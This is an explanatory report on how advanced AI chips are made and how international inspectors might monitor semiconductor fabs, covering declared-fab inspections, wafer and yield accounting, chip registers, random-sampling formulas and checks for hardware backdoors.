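# Inspecting semiconductor fabs and detecting small secret ones

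## How advanced chips are made and why anyone would watch the factories

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few fabs can make. Several researchers who have drafted international agreements to limit or halt AI development therefore want inspectors to monitor fabs, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors plants that handle nuclear material. No international body does this today. The evidence on whether such inspections could work consists of engineering facts, comparisons with nuclear inspection and published estimates, which are not equally reliable.

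### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a good example of an advanced chip for AI data centres. Newer chips are more powerful, but researchers still measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one H100.

Nvidia designs chips but owns no fabs, so it sends the H100 design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry (a company that makes chips for others under contract). The design becomes a set of masks, also called reticles, which are plates that carry the patterns for the chip's layers. Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A fab's size is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. Large fabs start tens of thousands, and small ones start about 1,000 or fewer.

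The fab builds the chip in layers by repeating one cycle, which Li (2023) describes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for the lithography company ASML. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. Lithography then prints the circuit pattern with light. The light passes through the mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it onto the resist, which changes chemically where the light falls. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the last. Developing washes away part of the resist, and etching with gases or chemical baths cuts the pattern into the film underneath. At some layers, the fab also bombards the silicon with ions to adjust how well it conducts, which makes the transistors, the chip's switches, work. The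 fab then removes the remaining resist and starts the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. ASML puts the number of steps in the hundreds and Li puts it in the thousands, evidently because they define a step differently. They roughly agree that a chip takes three to four months to go from design to production.

The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, more than 14 times shorter, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Even air absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors to steer it through a vacuum. TRUMPF's *What EUV lithography is* reports that a laser produces this light by striking droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Chipmakers reserve EUV for the layers with the finest features and print the rest with DUV. They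 can also print finer patterns with DUV by building up a layer in several passes, so a fab without EUV can still do some advanced work.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and names like "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels rather than measurements. The machines on ASML's *EUV lithography systems* page print 13 nm features but support nodes named 7 nm down to 2 nm. TSMC makes the H100 on a process called 4N. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100* lists that process as 5 nm, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* warns readers not to confuse it with N4, a different TSMC process. A treaty that banned chips "below 7 nm" would need a better definition than the node's name.

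When the layers are complete, the fab tests the circuits electrically and a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies, or unpackaged chips. The H100's die measures 814 mm² and holds 80 billion transistors. The die is close to the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm² according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). Nvidia's later Blackwell chip exceeds this limit by joining two dies. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 86 H100 dies by area alone, but a standard allowance for waste around the curved edge reduces that to a little over 60.

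Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Large dies have lower yields because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, and a larger die is more likely to be hit. If 40 fatal specks landed at random on a wafer, they would spoil more than a third of its H100-sized dies, but if the same wafer held a thousand small dies, they could spoil at most 40, or 4 per cent. Whether a die counts as working also depends partly on what the company chooses to sell. The full H100 die has 144 identical computing blocks, but the product has only 132 of them switched on, according to Wccftech, so a die with a few bad blocks can still be sold.

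A die must be packaged before it can be used. AI work needs a lot of data close to the processor, so the package includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. TSMC's packaging process mounts the H100 die and up to six HBM stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. The result has 80 GB of memory, which the processor can read at 3 terabytes a second. The memory comes from other companies' fabs. This complicates inspection because the dies on a wafer leaving the logic fab do not yet look like the finished AI chip.

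### What oversight would be for

The bluntest aim of monitoring chip factories is to stop production. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, sketch a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause on making new AI chips. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow about tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so most of the hardware that might prove dangerous did not yet exist. A pause also spares inspectors the hardest job in the field, working out what a chip is computing. Inspectors only have to confirm that a factory has made no new AI chips, which Barnett et al. think rival states could do independently and easily. But they accept that the plan's value depends on how soon it begins, and the stock of chips keeps growing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier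 AI chips worldwide.

A cap is milder than a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which production halts wherever monitors cannot track the chips and continues elsewhere, and a governing council may set annual limits. Those limits would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while keeping any state from building up a stockpile and then leaving the agreement. A cap is harder to check than a halt, since the fab is running and may be making phone chips with some of the same processes. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for multiplying matrices, but they also grant that a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward characteristics. The HBM is added only at packaging, so their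 list of stages to monitor runs from memory and logic fabrication through testing and packaging to assembly.

Oversight could also make sure that new chips carry agreed features. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way of verifying where a chip is. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, goes further, proposing chips that log traces of their own activity so that a verifier can later check whether they took part in a large training run. Such features are of little use unless every new chip has them, unaltered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that a state could plant a backdoor during production, and they estimate that chips with new features would take over a year to make up most of the stock. Barnett and colleagues rate checks on built-in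 controls "low" for technical readiness, below fab inspection ("medium") and verifiable shutdown of a fab ("high").

Shavit also proposes a register of who owns each AI chip, beginning with monitors who count what comes off the production line. Wafers and dies would travel to the packaging plant under secure transport, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The register would list each finished chip's permanent identity number with its owner's name, and inspectors would check the entries by random sampling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a register to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. The count begins at the factory because so many chips can go astray afterwards. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in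 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. A register that relied on buyers to report their chips would start out missing about that many.

Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include tracking chip production, but only three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Four of the six tracking proposals do not list inspections, so it is unclear who would check the fabs' own figures.

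### Why chips before data centres

Inspectors could instead look for data centres, the buildings where AI chips run. The biggest are easy to spot from their size, heat and power lines, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says states could probably find every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips.

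Scher and Thiergart doubt that this will last, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites with 5,000 each. Even if the split added 30 per cent to the cost, a determined state would pay it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By the estimate they use, the world already had some 500 data centres with more than 10 MW of capacity. The sites needed are also getting smaller. At the rates they cite, computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which halves the power for a fixed amount of computing in about eighteen months. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken around 1,000 in 2024.

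Later estimates of the detection limit are similar. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 would probably be easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites of 10 MW or more, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. These are informed judgements that nobody has tested against a state trying to hide its sites.

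Scher and Thiergart give two further reasons to watch fabs. The first is that data centres are the wrong thing to monitor. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of their power went to work other than AI, though the building boom has probably lowered that share, and some house classified government networks that any state would be reluctant to open. Inspectors who did get in would end up counting AI chips anyway. The second reason is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 fabs making AI chips by their count.

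Much of this case comes from Scher, Thiergart, Barnett and Abecassis, who have all written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting advanced AI development. But some evidence from outside the institute also supports it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, which suggests that owners are easier to trace than locations even without a register, though Epoch was looking only for large facilities.

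All of these authors would still monitor data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but relying mainly on the chips. Monitoring production does nothing about chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten also make the important claim that, as the amount of computing that matters falls, hidden data centres will become impossible to find before hidden fabs do, because any covert fab would be larger than the covert data centres of concern. They consider a covert fab for frontier chips infeasible today because the plant would be so large and complex.

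### Three ways to make chips in secret

Shavit's directory depends on other countries being able to detect each new fab. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks more closely at how a state might cheat. Baker imagines an agreement under which states report their advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation. Baker uses this example to argue that methods with nuclear precedents could police such an agreement, and says it is not a policy suggestion. Apart from the theft or diversion of chips already reported, a state could cheat in three ways.

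A state could under-report how many chips it makes at a declared fab, meaning one it has disclosed to inspectors, even if it accounts for the building and all the machines. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how many good chips a given number of wafers should produce. That is hard to estimate because yield, the share of chips that work, varies, and the fab's own engineers understand it far better than any visitor.

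A declared fab could contain undeclared machines, in which case even a perfect count from the declared machines would give the wrong total. Finding the undeclared ones depends on how much inspectors may see and measure in a plant full of trade secrets, and on whether they can be confident that the building contains nothing beyond what its plans show.

It could also run an undeclared fab, one it has reported to nobody. Inspectors have no right of routine entry to such a site. They can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but somebody must first suspect it. The suspicion might come from national technical means (a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals interception), from the trade in machines and materials, or from people who disclose it. How much a missed fab would matter depends on how small a fab can be and still make useful chips,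 and on how much those chips would add to the computing power its owner already has.

The nuclear record gives some reason to worry most about undeclared plants. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, the standard inspection agreements for states without nuclear weapons. But an earlier, weaker form of the same system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

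## What inspectors would do inside a declared fab

An inspection of a declared fab would begin with the state's own account of it, as nuclear inspections do. Each state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, and IAEA inspectors check the report. For chips, a state would list its fabs, the buildings on each site, the machines inside them and the number of wafers they can process. Baker describes in the most detail what inspectors might do next, in an appendix that adapts methods from nuclear arms control to an imaginary treaty on AI chips. The case for these methods relies on the analogy with nuclear inspections, but fabs differ from nuclear plants in ways that make some of the methods more effective and others less so.

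### Where a fab begins and ends

An extra machine is evidence of cheating only if the state has already declared how many it has. The declaration also makes some rough checks possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a fab's floor area and number of lithography machines to estimate the most chips it could make. The type of machine matters too, since a fab with EUV machines can make the latest generation of chips. But a fab with capacity for 30,000 wafers a month could declare 20,000 and make 25,000 without exceeding the estimated maximum. A lack of EUV machines also wouldn't prove that a fab makes only older chips, since DUV machines can make some advanced chips.

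Inspectors would next compare the building with its plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites, where an enlarged centrifuge hall would be a warning sign, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech. Baker would use the same check to find secret rooms in fabs. It should work well for detecting new construction, because a production line needs a cleanroom with its own air, power and pipework. It would miss undeclared chips made on declared machines in a declared room. The IAEA also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easy to inspect, as Scher and colleagues note in their draft treaty. New fabs could follow similar guidelines, but today's fabs were not designed for treaty inspections.

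A plan of a fab is of little use to inspectors if it leaves out a connected building that is part of the same production line. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe two buildings owned by SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced chips. A "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track, carries wafers between them, so they are effectively one fab for production, but US export rules treated them as two. One building made advanced chips for AI and was on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. The other could import many advanced machines because it officially ran only older processes.

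Patel and colleagues suspect from the layout that the second building's machines also served the first. This is reasonable, though the bridge alone does not prove it. They found similar neighbours elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, a startup that was not on the list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips, which was on it. Even without a bridge, a company can take delivery of a machine at a warehouse and move it later.

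A treaty would face the same problem as the export rules. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so it could leave the declared building for a few of them and come back. Inspectors allowed into only that building would count too few machines and underestimate what the whole complex could make. The obvious remedy is to draw the boundary around everywhere a wafer can travel. Baker mentions a precedent. Under the Additional Protocols, agreements that give the IAEA wider rights, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next door to nuclear ones, and let inspectors in. Patel and colleagues recommend that export controls treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. An inspection regime that did the same would have to cover fabs that make only older chips, which would add many sites to the fewer than 20 that make AI chips.

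### Machines, cameras and doors

Once inspectors had agreed on the boundary, they could tag the machines. The tags would be modelled on the IAEA's seals, more than 23,000 of which are in place at nuclear sites. Each seal has a unique number and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose random visits to confirm that each registered machine is still working on its registered production line at its registered fab. These visits would reveal whether a registered machine had been moved to a secret site. Because they would miss machines that were never tagged, Baker adds searches for undeclared machines and checks on what the fab buys. Such searches should be easier in a fab than in a data centre, because lithography machines are too large to remove from a cleanroom while inspectors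 wait to enter.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest locking machines to a single chip design, so that they can print another only after a representative of the overseeing body approves it. They had in mind a plant that makes only a small security processor, which would sit beside each AI chip and check how the chip's owner used it. A lock would suit such a plant well, but a foundry that makes many designs for many customers would need approvals constantly, and the overseeing body would have to understand each design it approved.

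To catch a fab that declares every machine but understates its output, Baker would fit instruments to the machines or their power supplies. Nuclear inspectors use similar online monitors to track enrichment at centrifuge plants. A counter on a lithography machine could record how many wafers the machine exposed, without relying on the fab's records. It would not show which chip was on the mask or how many of the finished dies worked. Even at an honest fab, the counts would not match the records exactly, because some wafers repeat a step that went wrong and others are used only to test the machines.

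Baker's cost estimates assume that instruments can do this without stopping production, but a full stocktaking at a large nuclear plant can occupy ten inspectors for one to two weeks, usually with the plant shut down. Doing the same in a fab would be awkward because so many wafers are in process at once. If each wafer takes about three months to process, a fab that starts 30,000 a month has about 90,000 unfinished wafers at any moment.

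Cameras can record activity between visits. The IAEA has more than 1,400 of them, along with 400 radiation and other sensors. In a fab, they could show a machine arriving, a wall going up or a carrier of wafers leaving by the wrong route. They would reveal little about the wafers, which travel in closed carriers. The record also has to be unbroken. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras from its centrifuge halls in 2025, and the Georgia Tech article warns that inspectors who regain access after such a gap may be unable to establish what happened during it. At a fab, a batch of chips could be made from start to finish, unrecorded, during a gap of three or four months.

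Inspectors would also need to watch the fab's gates, where Baker would station monitors to look for undeclared chips going out and undeclared machines or parts coming in. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could similarly keep a continuous watch at the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it, but they could not enter the vehicles or the plants.

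The comparison with missiles is good for machines but poor for chips. A missile needs a lorry, but one person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, which could contain about 1,500 H100-sized dies before yield losses. Monitors would therefore have to check small packages too. They could not treat every wafer that left as suspicious, because honest fabs send wafers elsewhere for packaging. Aarne and Petrie propose shipping these wafers in tamper-evident containers so the packaging plant could confirm that everything arrived.

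Chips could also leave a fab as scrap. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed security devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and Baker considers whether a state might report chips as melted when it had kept them. This matters more for AI chips than for most products, because a die with slightly too many defective computing blocks for Nvidia to sell might be recorded as scrap and still do useful work for a user who accepts the defects.

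### Inspectors on site

Some inspectors could stay at the fab permanently. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector present. Both are useful precedents for continuous supervision of private business, though the inspectors work for the plant's own government. Aarne and Petrie propose a more delicate arrangement, in which one person from each major bloc of countries is on site at all times.

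A resident inspector might notice building work, an unusual night shift or a door that is always locked, even where there are no cameras. But one or two inspectors cannot follow hundreds of machines that run day and night. They would also depend on the fab's engineers to explain what they saw, and those engineers might be hiding something.

Interviews could reveal what resident inspectors and instruments miss, such as a batch that an engineer knows about but that never appeared in the records. Baker would give inspectors broad authority to question staff and collect tips, and Scher and Thiergart also include employee interviews in their version of fab inspection. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop workers from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person interviews, which spare workers the risk of approaching inspectors first. Even so, employees who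 fear their government may lie to inspectors, and a hundred interviews that turn up nothing unusual would not rule out unusual activity.

The IAEA may also make unannounced visits to nuclear sites. Baker recommends short notice and random timing for chip inspections, with inspectors choosing a random sample of items to examine when they arrive. Wasil and colleagues describe how chemical weapons inspectors tour the plant, draw up a detailed plan, inspect the equipment and then go through the records. In a fab, this could take longer because everybody has to dress for the cleanroom. An hour's delay might be enough to remove a box of wafers, but not the large machines. For data centres, Baker would post inspectors at the exits to check whatever leaves a room they have not yet searched, and the same tactic would work in a fab. Surprise helps least when a fab understates its output, because the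 reported figures are false but nothing on site is out of place.

### How the proposals compare

Baker is the most optimistic about these methods in combination. In the appendix, Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large stock of chips at undeclared sites, including checks at data centres as well as at fabs. Baker tentatively judges that the strongest layers, including instruments on the production line and searches for hidden machines, could catch each attempted violation at least 90 per cent of the time. That figure is based on the nuclear record, not on a trial, and it assumes that instruments would track chips as well as they track uranium. Wasil and colleagues describe fab inspections in less detail and are more guarded, listing concealed manufacturing capacity as the obvious way to defeat them.

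Scher and Thiergart give physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs their top feasibility rating, "High", which means only that they know of no major technological obstacle. They think states could put these measures in place in under a year if the whole world had the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

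Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring from fabrication until each chip reaches a declared data centre, but it leaves the methods, and even the definition of an AI chip, to an unwritten annex. Its strength is that it imposes a halt where monitoring fails, until the treaty's technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. A fab that closes or changes its business remains under monitoring until the same body has supervised the closure or change.

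This puts the burden of uncertainty on the fab's owner, who would lose money by keeping inspectors out. In most of the other schemes, inspectors who cannot see enough can only report their doubts. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as acceptable, probably under heavy pressure from the companies waiting for chips. Even a complete ban on new AI chips would still require inspectors, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because they would have to confirm that the fabs still running were making only other kinds of chip.

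### Whether the chips match the design

If an agreement only limits the number of AI chips, inspectors need to recognise those chips and count them. The fab's own files could help inspectors recognise them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the handful of companies that make cutting-edge chips can see a good deal of their customers' designs, and that verifiers could infer a chip's performance from its design or from the finished product. If an agreement also requires every chip to carry a security feature, inspectors have a much harder task, because they must establish that the feature is there, that it works, and that nobody has added a secret way round it.

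*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) maps the ways someone could tamper with a chip, from design through manufacturing. The most serious culprit would be a state, which could insert a backdoor during design, fabrication or packaging and so compromise an entire production run, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. Ilhan and colleagues evaluated the existing defences and concluded that no single technique protects well enough. Each check leaves a gap at some other stage of the process.

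Inspectors could start with the design files. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine the design and then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. The experts might miss a subtle flaw. For example, Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two public encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie would make the designers justify every choice, so that a strange one stood out. But even a perfect review of the files would not stop a fab from altering the masks afterwards.

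Electrical tests come later and can cover every chip. Manufacturers already use them to check that chips work as designed. The tests are much less effective at revealing extra functions, and a chip with a hidden circuit that activates only on a rare signal could pass them all. Aarne and Petrie propose having an independent party repeat the tests and assigning chips to test sites at random, so that a cheater could not send the altered ones to a friendly laboratory.

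The most direct method is to take a chip apart and examine it. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes a complete teardown, after which analysts recover the patterns in the die and compare them with a design whose origin they can verify. This is slow work. According to All About Circuits, researchers who tried such comparisons on chips from 28 nm to 90 nm took thousands of images of the lowest layers, which contained several hundred thousand basic circuits. An H100, by comparison, is made with a much more recent process and has 80 billion transistors. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking some samples midway through production, which would help because later layers would not yet cover the earlier ones.

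A teardown destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand, and perhaps imaging only some of those. At that rate, if 1,000 chips had been altered, the sample would include at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time, but if only ten had been altered, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. That is worrying if a few chips can do harm, and Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model.

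An inspector who finds a hidden circuit must also be able to convince others, because the state could claim that the inspector invented it, and the analysis will have taken the chip apart. The online discussion *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* raised the idea of stopping the analysis halfway and keeping the rest of the chip as evidence, but it did not produce a full procedure. Keeping neighbouring dies may solve part of the problem. The same mask prints every H100 on a wafer, so if somebody had altered the mask, a second team could open another die and find the same circuit. That would not work for a change made to one chip during packaging.

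Ilhan and colleagues conclude that inspectors need several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Under the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, a cheat would have to subvert several machines without the overseers noticing, put a backdoor into particular batches, rig the random allocation so that those batches went to a corrupt test site, and hope that none ended up in the final sample. They consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. Their scheme concerns security processors, which are simpler than AI chips and could come from a purpose-built plant, so an existing AI fab would probably offer less protection. Still, the checks need not be perfect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the IAEA's standard as its model, under which tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can later find.

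### Trade secrets

Fabs have good reasons to keep strangers out. Process settings and yields come from years of expensive work, and fabs also hold secrets belonging to their customers and equipment makers. Some inspectors might come from countries that are trying to build rival industries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme may be reasonable for low-sensitivity data but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. An advanced fab's secrets are closer to the second group.

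Baker replies that nuclear inspections raised similar worries and went ahead anyway. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. They also let inspectors get close to sensitive things. This shows that governments will give up some secrecy when they care enough about an agreement, but it is weaker evidence about companies. A missile base keeps most of its value after a rival learns where it is, while a fab that revealed how it achieved its yields could lose its lead for good. Baker also warns that examining the chip-making machines, to check that they build the required features, might raise stronger security concerns than examining the chips.

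Restricting what inspectors see can reduce the exposure. Wasil and colleagues propose limited access, which in a fab might mean covering control screens and keeping visitors to agreed routes. The INF inspectors did not see the inside at all. With such limits, an inspector could count lithography machines without reading their settings, but would have to walk through the part of the building where a hidden room might be to rule one out.

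Sealed instruments could replace some of the visits. A device on a machine might send out only an encrypted count of wafers. Both sides would have to trust it, though. The fab would worry that it was recording more than the count, and the inspectors would worry that somebody had tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie's own scheme uses security processors, and they suggest that rival blocs each build one to the same specification, with the system locking down if the outputs disagree. Two wafer counters on one machine could work the same way. They would still need a casing that both sides trusted, and each bloc would have to let the other's device into its most valuable factories.

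Neutral inspectors are a third possibility. Ilhan and colleagues recommend independent verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. A fab might well prefer a neutral body to a rival's engineers. But few people understand advanced chipmaking well enough to catch cheating by experts, and many of them have worked for the companies they would inspect or for those companies' competitors. Scher and Thiergart would accept experts from the rival countries and rely on strict information security to prevent leaks.

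Software could reduce what those experts need to see, though the research is at an early stage. The *Overcoming Data Scarcity* paper describes using a few real chip images to generate artificial ones in which the circuit is heavily distorted. Laboratories could then train image-analysis software on these and share the software freely. The software would still need the real design for comparison when it examined a real chip. Several laboratories could also train a shared model without exchanging their images, but *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tested this and reconstructed sensitive data from what the laboratories did exchange. *BlindMarket* (2026) uses cryptography to let a buyer verify a block of chip design without the seller revealing it. That could help with reviewing design files, but it does not establish what a factory built.

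None of these remedies deals fully with yield. A fab could hide good chips by reporting them as failures, and chipmakers are especially reluctant to let competitors learn their true yields.

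## Counting wafers and chips

How many good chips a fab could hide by calling them failures depends on how closely inspectors can make its books balance. The books begin with wafers. Every wafer that enters the production line must leave as a finished wafer, leave as scrap or still be there, so over any period:

wafers in process at the start + wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + wafers in process at the end

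Suppose a fab has 60,000 unfinished wafers on 1 January. During the year it starts 240,000, ships 228,000 and scraps 9,000, so it should have 63,000 in process on 31 December. If inspectors find only 62,000, then 1,000 wafers are missing, enough for about 60,000 H100-sized dies. Wafers used to test the machines need their own line in the account, or a fab could pass off production wafers as test wafers.

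Nuclear inspectors keep the same kind of account, but they must measure their material as well as count it. Baker cites an IAEA description of a plant that may hold more than a hundred tonnes of material as powder, pellets, rods and scrap. Every measurement has some error, and at a large plant a small percentage is a lot of material. The IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, is 8 kg for plutonium. At a plant that separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg. An unexplained difference of that size might be only measurement error, or it might mean that someone had diverted enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

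Wafers are easier to account for because they can be counted individually. With instruments on the machines and monitors at the exits, the wafer count could in principle balance exactly. It is harder for inspectors to work out the number of chips from the number of wafers.

### Two percentage points of yield

The number of good dies is the number of finished wafers, times the dies on each wafer, times the yield. A fab might finish 20,000 wafers a month, which is about the most that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, thought SMIC would need to set aside for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in their baseline forecast. With 60 large dies on each wafer, the fab would make 14.4 million dies a year. If 72 per cent of them work but the fab reports a yield of 70 per cent, it can hide 288,000 good dies a year and still account for every wafer.

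An agreement on chips would need its own version of the significant quantity. Baker's cost estimates assume that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. The number of hidden dies in this example is nearly three times the upper figure, though the dies would still need packaging and memory.

A yield difference of two percentage points would be hard to detect from outside the fab. Yields rise as a fab gains experience, and Patel and colleagues expected that even small gains beyond their forecast would let SMIC make several million Ascend dies from a smaller share of its capacity. They called their yield figures conservative, which is reasonable for forecasting a company's output but unsuitable for auditing it.

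Outsiders can't be sure even of the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimated the world's supply of advanced wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up to include the roughly 10% of the market that TSMC does not control. It estimated 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers over about a year. That range spans 300,000 wafers, more than the fab in the example makes in a year.

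The fab's test records would reduce the uncertainty considerably. Because the fab tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, it can record a result for each position. To hide 288,000 good dies, it would have to falsify that many results or set the test so that working dies failed. Inspectors could retest some of the supposed failures.

A careful cheat would have removed the good dies by then, but the scrap would be 288,000 dies short, so somebody has to count the scrap and watch its destruction. For end-of-life chips, Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction and leave surveillance equipment running when they are away. The alternative is to keep the chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete. Inspectors could use either method for rejected dies too. Many wafers leave the fab whole, with the bad dies still on them, so much of this work would happen at the packaging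 plant. That plant would need its own account, since packaging also ruins some good dies.

A weakness of retesting is that inspectors would find usable dies even in an honest fab's scrap, because some rejected dies partly work, as the H100's spare computing blocks show. It would be safer to ignore the pass mark and account for every die. The mask fixes the number of dies on a wafer, and each would have to be either registered as a chip or destroyed in front of a witness. A fab could then gain nothing by lying about its yield, but anyone who counted the scrap would learn the true figure.

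### How many chips to check

Once chips are on a register, inspectors can check a random sample instead of all of them. Baker gives a formula, adapted from Shavit's, for the size of the sample:

n = F · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of chips to examine in a year, and N is the number of chips on the register. M is the number of chips a serious violation would involve, p is the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and F is the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the exercise. ln is the natural logarithm.

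The formula comes from the probability that inspectors miss every chip in violation. If M of the N chips are in violation, a random pick is compliant with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent picks are all compliant with probability (1 − M/N)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives the formula for a single round. It slightly overstates the number of picks inspectors need because it assumes they might choose the same chip twice.

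Suppose the register lists 5 million chips and 20,000 of them, or 0.4 per cent, are not at their listed locations. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need ln(0.05)/ln(0.996), or about 750 checks. Monthly rounds would take about 9,000 checks a year. If only 2,000 chips were missing, a single round would take about 7,500 checks.

The number of checks needed depends far more on the proportion of chips used in a violation than on the size of the register. Baker considers a deliberately extreme case, in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation needs only 10,000 of them. A 90 per cent chance of detection would take about 580,000 checks a year. That is roughly four times the 140,000 items that Baker estimates nuclear inspectors examine in their annual stocktakings, so it would be expensive but not absurd.

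The formula also works on the fab's rejects. The fab in the earlier example would report 4.32 million failed dies, and if the 288,000 good ones were still among them, one in 15 would work. Inspectors who retested 44 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a working one, so a cheat could not just leave good dies in the scrap and collect them later.

In a data centre, the inspectors would list chips by identity number and the operator would have to produce them. Baker adds a rule that sites must keep chips for a minimum time before sending them on. Otherwise a warehouse operator could always claim that a requested chip had left the day before.

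In practice, a random sample of 750 chips might be spread over hundreds of buildings, so inspectors would be tempted to visit a few sites and check many chips at each. This would reduce travel but make them much less likely to detect missing chips. If all 20,000 missing chips came from one site out of a hundred, inspectors who visited ten sites would have only a 10 per cent chance of including the right one, however many chips they checked at each.

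The checks would also find honest mistakes. If one entry in a thousand were wrong through carelessness, 750 checks would find at least one error more than half the time. A single missing chip would therefore be a reason to look further but would not prove cheating.

A more basic limit of the formula is that inspectors can only sample chips that are on the register. If a fab had hidden 288,000 dies before registration, inspectors could check all 5 million registered chips and find every one in its place. To find unregistered chips, they have to start from the hardware rather than the register. Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in a server room, read the identity numbers of some of them and look those numbers up. This would reveal unregistered chips mixed in with registered ones, but not an undeclared data centre.

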